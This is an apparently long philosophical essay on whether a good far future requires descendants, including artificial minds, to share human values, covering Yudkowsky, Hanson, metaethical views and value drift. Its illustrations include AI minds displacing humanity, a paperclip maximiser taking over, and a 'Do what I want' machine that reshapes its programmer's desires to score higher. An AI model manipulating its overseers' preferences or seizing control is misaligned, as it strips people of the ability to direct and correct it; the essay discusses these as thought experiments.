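# Must a stable conception of the good survive into alien future generations?

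## The question and the terms it needs

Human values have changed throughout history and will probably keep changing. Can a distant future be good if the beings who live in it no longer share our idea of what is good? This question belongs to ethics and to metaethics, which studies what moral claims are about and what could make them true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, holds in his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future cut off from human values would be nearly worthless. The economist Robin Hanson replies that all distant descendants will seem strange to their ancestors and that this is no reason to reject them. He counts artificial minds among those descendants, as the title of his Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) indicates.

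The online essay *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* compares two imagined futures that illustrate the problem. In one, artificial minds displace everyone remotely human soon after people build them, and fill the world with activities of their own. In the other, humanity spends a million years developing itself and becomes what the essay calls "galaxy-beings". If someone alive today watched videos from both worlds, most of what they saw would make no sense to them, and little of it would seem to matter. The comparison leaves aside near-term harm, such as the fate of the displaced people, and covers only what comes later.

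One of these futures might be better than the other because it contains conscious beings who enjoy their lives, while the other contains no experience at all. Or it might be better because it continues projects that people care about now, such as research, friendship and teaching, in very odd forms. A third possibility, which the essay relies on most, is that it is better because humanity's own developing judgement guided each step towards it. A viewer might recognise the surviving projects, but no video could show whether anyone was conscious or whether the decisions that led there had been wise.

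Writers on the long-term future care about this question because most future lives may belong to beings unlike us. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates that there could be 10²⁷ future lives if biological humans settle the Solar System to its capacity, and 10³⁰ if digital persons do.

### Four questions that people run together

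The disagreement is hard to follow partly because it contains four separate questions:

1. By what standard should anyone judge a future?
2. Must the inhabitants of a good future hold that standard themselves?
3. Are they likely to hold it?
4. Should people now act to make them hold it?

A paper on the economics of artificial general intelligence, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), shows how much turns on the choice of standard. It defines total welfare W as

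$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,\left[\,U(C_Y) + \lambda\, V(X_A)\,\right]dt$$

Here U(C_Y) is the utility that humans get, V(X_A) is the value assigned to the resources that flow to artificial agents, and r is the rate at which later benefits are discounted. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agents' share counts. If λ is 0, which the paper calls the Parasite View, whatever the agents absorb is a loss. If λ is 1, the Successor View, their share counts in full. The physical course of events can be the same in both cases, so choosing λ takes a moral judgement that further facts about resources cannot settle. Setting λ also leaves open whether V should measure happiness, achievement or something else. The discount rate is a moral choice too. At 1 percent a year, a benefit a thousand years away gets a weight of about 1 in 22,000, so the far future barely affects the sum.

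Whether a future's inhabitants must hold the standard by which it is judged depends on the standard. A future could score highly on happiness even if nobody in it thought happiness important, just as sheep can live well by a measure of welfare that no sheep has ever considered. Other standards can be met only if the inhabitants hold them. If what matters is that people love justice for its own sake, a world of beings indifferent to justice fails, however fairly its institutions treat them. Holding a standard may also make it more likely to be met. Yudkowsky thinks this effect is strong, since valuable things come about because someone who values them works to produce them.

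Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), proposes the systematic study of future values and separates how values will change from how they should. The first is a matter of prediction. Forethought, a research organisation, expects very large shifts over long periods, whether or not artificial intelligence drives them. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, would not guarantee agreement. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives humans and artificial minds only a "decent chance" of converging if moral truths are real, because it is unclear what those truths are or how a mind discovers them. A mind could also recognise an obligation and fail to act on it. *Analyzing the Moral Value of Unaligned AIs* disputes the common view that artificial minds must end up with alien or random preferences unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to prevent it. MacAskill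 (2025), in *Better Futures*, asks the related question of whether most people will aim at the good. They might do so and still understand it in a way that nobody now would recognise.

None of this settles what anyone should do. Danaher observes that a person convinced that present morality is correct has a reason to protect it against change, while a person who doubts it has a reason to find out where moral progress lies and pursue it early. Someone could also believe that the future will be worse without our values and still deny that one generation has the right to impose its values on later ones.

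### The terms

A conception of the good is what a person, group or generation takes to be worth having or bringing about, which may differ from what is in fact good. Danaher contrasts two such conceptions, using an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. Buddhist communities usually play down the value of the individual self and of righteous anger, while Western liberal communities embrace both. A standard of evaluation is the measure anyone uses to judge a future better or worse. A person who ranks futures by how little suffering they contain can apply that standard to a planet inhabited only by wild animals.

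Value change is any difference between the values held earlier and later in a line of descent, whatever its cause or merit. Most societies long regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men, but that view lost acceptance over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Danaher points out that someone who believes in timeless moral truths can accept this history, because people's awareness of those truths may change. People may also keep an abstract value but revise what they think it requires, as when a society committed to justice comes to think that justice requires progressive taxation.

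Value drift is value change that the earlier holders would not endorse even after reflection. It can be hard to tell whether a given change qualifies. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson lists the abandonment of the old gods among the changes that ancient people would have hated. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answers that much ancient worship was a kind of transaction, and that someone who prayed to Apollo for practical benefits would not mind stopping once the benefits no longer depended on it. Whether the loss of the old religion was drift or ordinary value change depends on which of them is right about the worshippers.

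Moral growth is value change that improves on the earlier values by some defensible standard. The end of slavery is the usual example. A change can be both growth and drift, because growth is judged by a standard and drift by what the earlier holders would accept. For a slaveholder whom no amount of reflection could move, abolition would be drift from his values and also growth by the standard of equal moral status. Many changes are neither, such as a shift in musical taste that the ancestors wouldn't mind and that no moral standard ranks.

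A descendant is a later being that takes its features from us by genes, culture or design. Examples include a grandchild, a pupil who picks up a teacher's habits of thought, and an artificial mind that people design to think as they do. Hanson uses the word more broadly in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, following the general theory of Darwinian selection, where it covers any later thing that an earlier thing causes and that shares its tendency to cause more of the same. This includes novels, computer viruses and even pebbles that other pebbles have knocked into motion, though Hanson thinks such lineages worth little because they share few features with us, cannot reproduce without us or soon die out. Some of his readers objected that biologists use the word for biological offspring, and that stretching it gives nobody a reason to care about the new cases as they care about their children.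 Like Hanson's definition, the one used here depends only on where a being's features came from, not on whether we should care about it. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026), which covers institutions and family lines as well as software, similarly separates whether a later entity structurally continues an earlier one from whether anyone should recognise it as the continuing entity.

An alien successor is a being that comes after humans, holds the power they held, and has values humans would not recognise as their own. Travellers from another star who settled an Earth emptied by plague could be alien successors without being descendants. A great-grandchild with familiar values is a descendant but not an alien successor. An artificial mind that people built, and that came to rule them and pursue aims they could not share, would be both a descendant and an alien successor.

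A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A small child is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, because it cannot yet act rightly or wrongly. *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* takes up a point from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that being a moral patient is different from being a good successor, and that the relation between the two is subtle. A torturer can suffer, and his suffering counts, but that is no reason to want him to inherit the world. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the same distinction in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a web supplement to their book on superintelligence. They care about the welfare of minds whose values are nothing like ours, but refuse to give absolute power to a mind that would leave room for no one else. Nobody knows which artificial minds, if any,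 will be moral patients. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. These traits make a system a natural candidate for moral consideration, but they don't show that it has interests.

### Alien in body, in way of life, in values

"Alien" can mean at least three things. A being may be alien in body, such as a mind that runs on silicon and has no face but loves its friends and hates to see them hurt. It may be alien in its way of life, spending its days on work and pleasures that no present-day human could understand. Or it may be alien in its values, ultimately caring only about things no human would recognise as worth caring about. All three are possible because biological minds occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World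 with Digital Minds*.

Almost nobody in this debate is troubled by the prospect of future beings with strange bodies and strange lives. Yudkowsky describes a galaxy of beings who look nothing like him, enjoy things he cannot empathise with and trade in goods he cannot imagine, and he regards that as the future going well. In such a case, the observer and the inhabitants still share a standard. The observer may need a long time to see that life there is good, but once he understood it, they would agree about what makes it good. If their values differ, understanding would not bring that agreement. The inhabitants may see a triumph where the observer sees waste, even though neither is mistaken about any ordinary fact. Only alienness in values forces someone to decide all at once whose standard counts, whether it matters that the inhabitants reject the observer's, and whether the observer may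 do anything about it.

The border between a strange way of life and strange values is not sharp. Yudkowsky's good future includes beings who ally "to pursue incomprehensible objectives", and an incomprehensible objective could reflect either. A Roman farmer taken to a particle accelerator would have no idea what the physicists wanted, but after a patient explanation he might recognize their curiosity from his own life. Values are fully alien if they stay foreign after the explanation. It is unclear how much time to allow for the explanation, which for the galaxy-beings could take many human lifetimes. So a viewer cannot tell from the two videos whether the beings have alien values or only an alien way of life.

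People also disagree about which kind to expect. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* asks which forms of otherness are fair grounds for fear, and gives a propensity to murder as a clear case. It reads Hanson as expecting artificial minds to have values that are not very alien, because people will shape those minds to fill roles made for humans. On that reading, he and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what will happen and partly about what would be acceptable if it did.

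### The main positions

Some writers, including Yudkowsky, would make sure that whoever controls the future inherits human values. Others, of whom Hanson is the best known, would let values change with circumstances and accept the beings who result. A third group would judge a future by the welfare of whoever lives in it, whatever those beings value. A fourth would judge it by how its values came about, accepting new values that developed freely and thoughtfully and rejecting those that arose by force or accident.

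Preserving human values can leave room for them to change. Yudkowsky and Soares call a civilisation permanently locked into the values of twenty-first-century humans "outright dystopian", and they also want to pass on the capacity to learn and improve. The positions can also be combined, because preserving values and letting them change are policies, while welfare and the manner of change are standards for judging the outcome. A utilitarian, who ranks futures by total welfare, could support either policy, depending on whether she expects human values or their replacements to produce happier lives.

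## What could stay fixed while values change

A conception of the good could be "stable" in at least four ways, any of which can hold without the other three. People could keep the content of their values, the things they think are worth having. They could keep the standard by which they judge a whole future. They could keep the procedure by which they revise their values, such as public argument or the study of scripture. Or the line of descent could continue.

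One thing that could stay fixed is the content of values, meaning which goods people prize. Suppose a plague empties Earth of humans, and the star travellers who settle it happen to prize friendship, health and knowledge exactly as humans did. The travellers rank futures only by how the worst-off person fares, whereas humans ranked them by the total amount of these goods. They also change their minds only when a priest reports a vision, whereas humans did so through argument. The two peoples share no ancestor or teacher.

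A standard can also be the only thing that stays fixed, such as one that ranks futures by how little suffering they contain. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned draft on the long-run future of values, raises the possibility that humans die out, other mammals survive, and high intelligence evolves again within the next billion years. If the descendants of raccoons built a civilisation that lived for competitive display and settled moral disputes by combat, the same standard would still apply to it.

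Suppose an island people decide questions of value by open assembly and vote, and then die out. A thousand years later, settlers who have never heard of them come up with the same procedure. The islanders voted for peace and judged futures by how contented people were, but the settlers, who start from different convictions, vote for military glory and judge futures by conquests.

The line of descent is perhaps the easiest thing to keep, since it continues as long as each generation raises the next, even if nothing else survives. A pacifist sect might read scripture together to decide how to live, and judge the future by whether people obey God. Its great-great-grandchildren could be mercenaries who take their morals from their captain and measure success in plunder.

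In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), the philosophers Dale and Saad make similar distinctions when they ask what people should align powerful AI systems with. Psychological targets, such as human preferences, resemble content. Procedural targets, such as whatever a referendum selects, resemble procedure. Normative targets, such as maximising utility or acting with compassion, resemble a standard. Their list has no counterpart to descent, the only one of the four that Hanson's word "descendants" guarantees.

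### Two generations that rank two worlds in opposite order

Let V_s(w) be the worth of world w by the standard of generation s. In world A, people live in close and lasting friendships and discover little. In world B, they live mostly alone and make great discoveries. Generation 1 cares most about companionship, and its values survive in world A. Generation 2 cares most about understanding and lives in world B. The scores below are invented.

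| | World A: friendship, few discoveries | World B: solitude, many discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of generation 1 | V_1(A) = 9 | V_1(B) = 4 |
| Standard of generation 2 | V_2(A) = 3 | V_2(B) = 8 |

Generation 1 ranks A above B and generation 2 ranks them the other way round, so the content of values has changed. Both generations may know everything there is to know about life in the two worlds. Anyone comparing the worlds can still keep the standard fixed by using only one row of the table. Comparing the 9 in the top row with the 8 in the bottom row would mix two standards, and the one-point difference would mean nothing.

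The same reversal can occur within one life. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain except on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he regrets it. The philosopher Sharon Street describes the earlier and later stages of such a person as effectively at war. Two generations can conflict in the same way, though the earlier one may never meet the beings who have to live with its decision.

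### What four metaethical views imply

Realists hold that one ranking of A and B is correct, regardless of who accepts it. Christine Korsgaard calls this position "substantive realism" and defines it as the view that good methods of moral reasoning are good because they track moral facts that exist independently of those methods (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*, 2011). The realist's standard can be written V_R(w), where R does not refer to any generation, and it stays the same when people's values change. Generations 1 and 2 rank A and B in opposite orders, so at most one of them is right, and both are wrong if A and B are equally good.

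For a subjectivist, the good depends on what valuers care about. David Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes roughly that something is a value if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. He then asks who "we" are. If "we" means the people alive now, and they are generation 1, then the top row applies and A is better. A remains better even after generation 1 has died, because the theory refers to their attitudes, not those of whoever is alive later. Yudkowsky's metaethics, which ties "good" to what humans care about on reflection, is close to this view.

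This makes the good stable, but only by tying it to the values held at one particular time. Generation 2 can later apply the same theory, using "we" to mean itself, and conclude that B is better. A subjectivist who insists that "we" always means generation 1 has to explain why that generation is privileged. She could answer that nobody can value anything from outside their own values, so she must start from hers. That explains why she uses V_1, but it gives generation 2 no reason to use it.

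Relativists accept this symmetry. Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) defines metaethical relativism as the view that no single morality is true or most justified. If moral truth is relative to a generation, "A is better" is true for generation 1 and false for generation 2, without contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), critics object that this leaves no disagreement. If one person says it is sunny and someone elsewhere says it isn't, both can be right, and they aren't disagreeing. The generations in the table do seem to disagree, since at most one of their favoured worlds can come about. A relativist can reply that the conflict is practical, because the generations want incompatible things even if neither has made a mistake.

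Relativists also need to say what V_1 measures. It could be what most members of generation 1 believe, or what their most basic standards imply. The second reading allows the majority to be wrong. Americans before the Civil War had heard arguments against slavery that drew on values they already held, so a relativist can say that slavery was wrong by their own basic standards, whatever most of them thought. According to the encyclopedia entry, however, it is not obvious that every supposed case of moral progress fits this pattern.

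Constructivists place the standard in a process of reasoning. They hold that normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. The best-known example is the philosopher John Rawls's original position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes it as a situation in which free and equal citizens agree on terms of cooperation without knowing who they are or what they deeply care about. If members of both generations entered such a discussion, nobody would know whether they preferred friendship or discovery, so nobody could vote for their own row of the table. They might reject both worlds and choose one with room for both kinds of life.

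Whether constructivist reasoning always reaches the same conclusions depends on its starting point. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must, to be coherent, value the capacity for rationality in themselves and in others. If she is right, both generations share some duties, such as not deceiving people. Those duties might still not settle the choice between A and B, since people could honour them in either world. Street's constructivism starts from the attitudes that valuers actually have. Dale and Saad explain that, on this view, if evolution had gone differently, attitudes would have been different, and so would the moral facts. Generations 1 and 2 could therefore disagree even if each reflected perfectly.

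In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) identifies such failures to converge as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. *Should we expect moral convergence?* describes philosophers' differing responses to this problem. Michael Smith holds that claims about what people have reason to do are true only if fully rational creatures would come to want the same things, and he is fairly confident that they would. If they wouldn't, then on his view neither generation can truly claim that there is reason to prefer its world. David Sobel doubts that they would converge but still holds a subjectivist view.

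Specifying the ideal conditions is also difficult. The draft argues that if there is one correct way to idealise people's preferences, it is as hard to explain as the realist's moral facts, which the theory was meant to avoid. If each person's own preferences determine how to idealise them, the results may differ widely, because some people will want to become more consistent and others won't care. A constructivist could reply that a rule of reasoning is easier to accept than a moral fact, because people already rely on such rules whenever they argue. That reply is stronger for basic logical consistency than for a rule that would settle the choice between friendship and discovery.

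### Futures that approve of themselves

Suppose a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an agent with a goal humans find worthless, takes over from humanity and fills the reachable universe with paperclips. Call this world P. By the maximiser's own standard, P is as good as a world can be, so V_P(P) takes the highest value on its scale.

If each age should be judged only by its own standard, P passes, and so does any other future whose rulers are content with it. A civilisation of torturers who see nothing wrong with torture passes, and their victims' opinion counts only if the theory lets victims help set the standard. The only ages that fail are those that fall short of their own standards, so a society of anxious reformers would do worse than the maximiser.

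No one can rank two futures this way either. Suppose V_P(P) is 100 and V_1(A) is 9. Multiplying every number on generation 1's scale by 20 doesn't change its preferences, but it raises V_1(A) to 180. A now seems better than P, though nothing in either world has changed. Without a standard that covers both worlds, neither comparison means anything, and even the question of whether to prevent P or bring it about would have no answer.

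The trouble extends beyond the maximiser. *Deep disagreement across moral revolutions* examines the worry that a moral revolution may look like progress only because it changed the standards people judge it by. Defining the good as whatever people eventually agree on runs into similar trouble. *Should we expect moral convergence?* points out that if present actions can affect where people converge, an action could make itself right by changing what they converge on, and so could the opposite action. A government that planned to indoctrinate everyone for ever could justify the plan by its expected success.

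The relativist's best reply is to reject the rule that each age may be judged only by its own standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism distinguishes agent relativism, which applies the standards of the people being judged, from appraiser relativism, which applies the standards of whoever is judging. The test defeats agent relativism. Appraiser relativism, which the entry calls the more common position, lets generation 1 use V_1 to judge every world, including worlds where nobody shares its values. V_1(P) is close to zero, and generation 1 can rank P below both A and B and try to prevent it.

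The appraiser relativist cannot say that the maximiser has made a mistake, though she can plausibly deny that this matters much. Proof that paperclips are worthless would not stop an agent that cares only about paperclips, so the realist gains no practical advantage over it. The limitation does affect arguments between humans. When one person fears P and another welcomes it as the next stage of evolution, a realist can say that one of them is wrong, while an appraiser relativist can say so only if the two share a basic standard. Her reply also gives up any support that relativism seemed to offer for accepting alien successors, because "Who are we to judge them?" has force only against someone who thinks that judging requires a standard outside one's own.

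Some relativists try to limit which moralities can be true. In his later work, Wong argues that several can be, but that every true morality must promote social cooperation and individual flourishing. A lone maximiser that cooperates with no one and has no notion of a flourishing life would then have no true morality, however satisfied it was. This deals well with the maximiser. But Wong derives his limits from human needs and the circumstances of human life, so they might not apply to many other alien successors, such as those who feel no self-interest and raise no families, or who share one mind between a billion bodies.

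Bernard Williams's "relativism of distance", by contrast, limits appraisal to outlooks that people could really adopt without losing their grip on reality. He thought it inappropriate to call a medieval samurai's outlook just or unjust, since nobody today could adopt it. Most alien outlooks would then be beyond appraisal too. But the far future, unlike the samurai's world, partly depends on what people do now. Even if nobody alive could live by a future outlook, someone may have to decide whether to bring it about, and that decision requires some kind of evaluation.

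### A good that nobody believes in

Realism avoids the problem of self-approval, because V_R(P) stays the same however pleased the maximiser is. It also gives the most secure kind of stability. 17 would still be prime if every mathematician died, and a realist can say that torture would still be bad even if nobody thought so. But the fact that V_R stays fixed does not guarantee that anyone will accept it, so a realist can consistently expect a future in which every inhabitant is wrong about the good for ever.

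Street argues that humans may already be in that position. Dale and Saad illustrate the reasoning behind this type of argument with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Street says that natural selection heavily shaped human values, and that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths helped anyone reproduce. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, our values would then be very unlikely to match them. She takes this as a reason to reject realism. Someone who accepts the argument but remains a realist has to admit that the good may be perfectly stable and almost entirely unknown. Dale and Saad call the standing of such arguments extremely controversial,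 partly because an argument against most of our beliefs at once may be less credible than the beliefs themselves.

*Should we expect moral convergence?* asks whether later civilisations would find the moral truth, and distinguishes externalist from internalist realism. Externalists hold that a person can recognise that something is good without being motivated to pursue it, so future beings could know V_R in full and ignore it. Internalists hold that recognition brings motivation with it, which removes that obstacle but leaves the problem of getting people to recognise the truth. The draft argues that the values a species ends up with will depend heavily on the values it started with. Human preferences come from monkeys and not from bees, lobsters or tigers, and it would be lucky if ours were close enough to the truth to lead us there when theirs were not.

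This argument is weaker if reasoners tend to reach moral truths as reliably as mathematical ones. Bees that evolved intelligence would presumably discover the same primes we did. The draft suggests that, in ethics, beings who experience certain states may see directly that those states are good and, if they want to do right, will conclude that more of them would be better. Past agreement between human societies could also count as evidence, provided they reached it independently. But beings who explored few kinds of experience could miss the best ones. Civilisations might also converge on valuing whatever makes them rich, powerful or numerous instead of what is good.

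The odds of moral convergence matter for what people do now. According to the draft, if the chance is 50 percent, the best plan is probably to avoid extinction and permanent lock-in and leave the rest to later generations. If the chance is one in a billion, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point raises the chance of the best outcome by only 1 in 100 billion, and promoting particular values starts to look more worthwhile. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these figures. *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (Danaher and Hopster, 2022) sets out eight possible responses to the likelihood that morality will change again.

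### Fifty small steps

The table compares two generations with sharply opposed values. Real change may come in steps that nobody minds. Suppose that each generation keeps 95 percent of the values of the one before. After 50 generations, which is about 1,250 years at 25 years each, the share of the original values that remains is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8 percent. More than half have gone after 14 generations.

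The calculation assumes that people's values are separate items that count equally, that the rate of loss never changes, that each surviving value is equally likely to be lost, and that lost values never return. None of these assumptions is quite true, and the result depends heavily on which values are lost. Suppose each generation replaces five values in a list of 100. If the same five places on the list change every time, as with fashions in music or dress, 95 of the original values remain after 50 generations. If each generation drops the five oldest values, none of the originals remain after 20. Neighbouring generations are equally similar in all these cases, so an observer can infer very little about the long run from close agreement between parents and children.

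Now suppose that each generation approves of any successor that shares at least 90 percent of its values. The founding generation approves of its children, who share 95 percent, and its grandchildren, who share about 90.3 percent, but not its great-grandchildren, who share about 85.7 percent. Because each handover requires only that parents approve of their own children, all 50 handovers pass, even though the founders would reject the last generation, which shares about 8 percent of their values.

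This can happen even when every step looks like an improvement and not merely a tolerable change. Start in world A, where friends meet for a long feast every evening. The founders agree to shorten the feast by ten minutes so that they can finish a promising piece of research, and by their own standard they are better off. Their children grow up with more research and slightly less company, come to care a little more about discovery, and cut another ten minutes. Many generations later people live in world B and no longer meet. If w_0, w_1 and w_2 are three successive worlds, the first two judgements are

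$$V_0(w_1) > V_0(w_0) \quad \text{and} \quad V_1(w_2) > V_1(w_1)$$

If V_0 and V_1 were the same standard, we could infer that w_2 is better than w_0. But the standard changes between the two judgements, so we can't infer how the founders would rank w_2. They might think it much worse than w_0. If they had foreseen the whole sequence, they might have refused to give up the first ten minutes, although that change on its own did them good.

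The founders' disapproval doesn't by itself show that the last generation lives badly. It does for a subjectivist who fixes the standard at V_0, but a realist would ask whether V_R rose or fell, and V_R could have risen at every step while the founders' opinion of the result steadily fell.

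## Yudkowsky's argument that human values must be carried forward

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a good future must inherit human "morals and metamorals" in detail. Morals here are what people value. Metamorals are the standards they use to criticise and revise those values, as when someone decides that a prejudice she grew up with is unfair. A realist could hope that the world improved as the founders' feasts gave way to research, but Yudkowsky thinks there is no basis for such a hope once human values are lost.

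The essay draws its conclusion from a long run of earlier posts and leaves most of the steps to them. In order, the argument goes like this:

1. Human values have many parts, and people care about many of those parts for their own sake.
2. Evolution put them there through a particular history.
3. Minds with a different history need not share them, however intelligent those minds are.
4. Losing a single part can leave a future with almost no worth, even if all the others survive.
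5. Changing values for the better takes a criterion of improvement, and only human brains contain that criterion.

If this is right, a future whose rulers lack human values will very probably be worthless, and it will stay that way because nobody will be left who wants to restore those values.

### Where the many parts came from

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why selection did not produce creatures who care only about copying their genes. Such creatures would eat because food helped them to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets stopped helping. He answers that animals had brains long before any brain could grasp so abstract a goal. An animal in autumn cannot work out that sugar will become fat, which will carry it through the winter so that it can mate in spring. Genes that made sugar taste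 good got the same result without foresight.

Animals acquired many rewards of this kind, for building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and finding things out. When human ancestors learned to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. They kept wanting them even when getting them no longer helped with reproduction, which is why people use contraception and listen to Bach. Yudkowsky describes the outcome as one goal splintered into "a thousand shards of desire".

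One early reader of *Value is Fragile* doubted that the separate parts of human values matter so much. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, judged positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. If engineers lost all 8,000, they could still build an equally good machine from the single aim of winning. Another reader answered that the parts were replaceable only because they were means to that aim. If Deep Blue had enjoyed each part for its own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, and it would not have cared that its programmers wanted victories. People are in the same position with evolution, since a mother who learns that her love for her children exists because it spread genes doesn't start caring about genes instead.

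Yudkowsky argues that people easily project their own values onto other minds. His example is old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed that a creature with a separate evolutionary history would find her attractive, as if her attractiveness didn't depend on who was looking. In the discussion after his essay, Yudkowsky rated how likely two kinds of mind were to have some familiar human traits.

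| Trait | Evolved alien species | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Boredom that calls for steady novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

Yudkowsky rated pleasure and pain as likely in evolved aliens because natural selection can find learning by reward more easily than planning. A reader complained that he gave little argument for his other ratings. Still, the ratings show that he never thought all non-human minds were equally distant from ours.

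### A mind without boredom and a mind without experience

Suppose a mind has nearly every human value but lacks the dislike of repetition. It finds the best experience it can, then replays it until the end of time, using all the matter it can reach. In Yudkowsky's view, this future is a waste, even though everything else humans care about went into choosing the experience.

A natural reply is that any intelligent mind would seek novelty because novelty is useful. Yudkowsky answers that useful exploration soon runs out, and a simple model shows why. An agent will live for T days. Each new experience takes a day and scores anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and the agent can repeat anything it has already tried. If it tries n experiences and then repeats the best one, it loses on average about half a point a day while exploring and about 1/n of a point a day afterwards, compared with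 a perfect score. The total loss is roughly

$$\frac{n}{2} + \frac{T}{n}$$

which is smallest when n = √(2T). For a life of a million days, n is about 1,400. The agent spends 0.14 percent of its life trying things and the remaining 99.86 percent repeating one of them. A person in its place would want something new within days, even knowing that it would probably be worse.

The agent would explore for longer if its surroundings kept changing or if rivals kept inventing things. Another reader of the essay, who raised a similar doubt, agreed that relentless pursuit of a slightly wrong goal would make a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over all others. He thought competing agents would produce a more complex world. Yudkowsky's example does assume a mind that nobody can interrupt, but competition would produce only as much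 variety as helps the competitors, and might produce none that anyone enjoys.

His next example is a mind that knows which feelings humans enjoy most but does not care whether those feelings correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. It may feel constantly surprised although nothing new happens to it.

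The opposite case is a mind that keeps every human value except the value of subjective experience. It makes real discoveries and never repeats one, but no one is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. If it is, he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

In each case one missing part spoils the rest because human values depend on one another. People want someone to enjoy the discoveries, and they want that enjoyment to come from something real. The surviving parts therefore can't be valued separately and added up. The examples are not equally convincing. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, would call the endlessly replayed experience a triumph if it were pleasant enough. The unconscious discoverer is harder to defend as a good outcome, since there is nobody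 whose life could be going well.

Yudkowsky says that some losses would do limited damage, but he offers no test for telling these from the fatal ones. His examples also remove whole values. Whether a slight distortion would do as much damage depends on how wide a range of futures comes close to the best, and Forethought distinguishes several views on that question.

### "Right" as a fixed question

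In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that even if goodness depends on what humans care about, nobody could make a future good by changing what humans care about. He gives the example of a machine instructed to "Do what I want". The machine scores the world by whether the programmer gets what he wants, giving more weight to stronger desires.

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
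|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | 60 |

The programmer starts with a weak desire for X, which is hard to get. The machine does best if it alters him until he strongly desires Y, such as iron atoms, and then makes a great deal of iron. Banning it from altering him would not help much, because talking to someone also alters them. Even if the machine ignores how strongly he wants things, it still does better by making him want something that is certain to be available.

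People don't evaluate futures in this way. Nobody hopes to be turned into a lover of iron in order to be easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky compares two calculators on which someone presses 2, + and 3. The first is built to find the sum of 2 and 3, so only 5 is correct. The second is built to find what it will itself display, so any number it displays is correct. He thinks human morality resembles the first calculator. It consists of questions such as how to keep friends from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun, along with many others, but not the question of what people will end up wanting.

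The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's position as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it makes what a person should do depend on what that person would do. If a drug made everyone love cruelty, however much they knew, then on Ord's summary someone who took it could truly say that he should be cruel. On Yudkowsky's view, the drug changes which question people are asking, and cruelty remains a wrong answer to the original question.

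In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky says that "should" stands for an enormous computation, too long for anyone to write down, which includes both what people value now and the arguments that would change their minds if they heard them. A person's present values are therefore only an approximation to what he calls right. This lets him say that slaveholding ancestors made a mistake and did not merely have different tastes.

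He also explains how a property can depend on a mind's way of computing and still be a matter of fact. He imagines creatures who look at any group of objects and automatically see the remainder when the number of objects is divided by five, without knowing how they do it. Seventeen apples would look "two-ish" to them. No separate ingredient in the apples makes them two-ish, but a creature who called them three-ish would be wrong.

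Yudkowsky judges every world by V_1, the standard of the generation that is speaking, including every revision that generation would accept after hearing good arguments. He has called this standard objective but not universal. One critic complained that he writes about ethics as a human among humans, whereas a theory of what morality is should step outside that role. Yudkowsky would probably give the subjectivist's reply that nobody can value anything from outside their own values.

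### The pebble sorters

*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008) makes the same points through a parable. The members of an imaginary species care most about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, though none of them can say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps had sizes such as 23 and 29. A revered leader, Biko, proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and centuries passed before educated opinion turned against it. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

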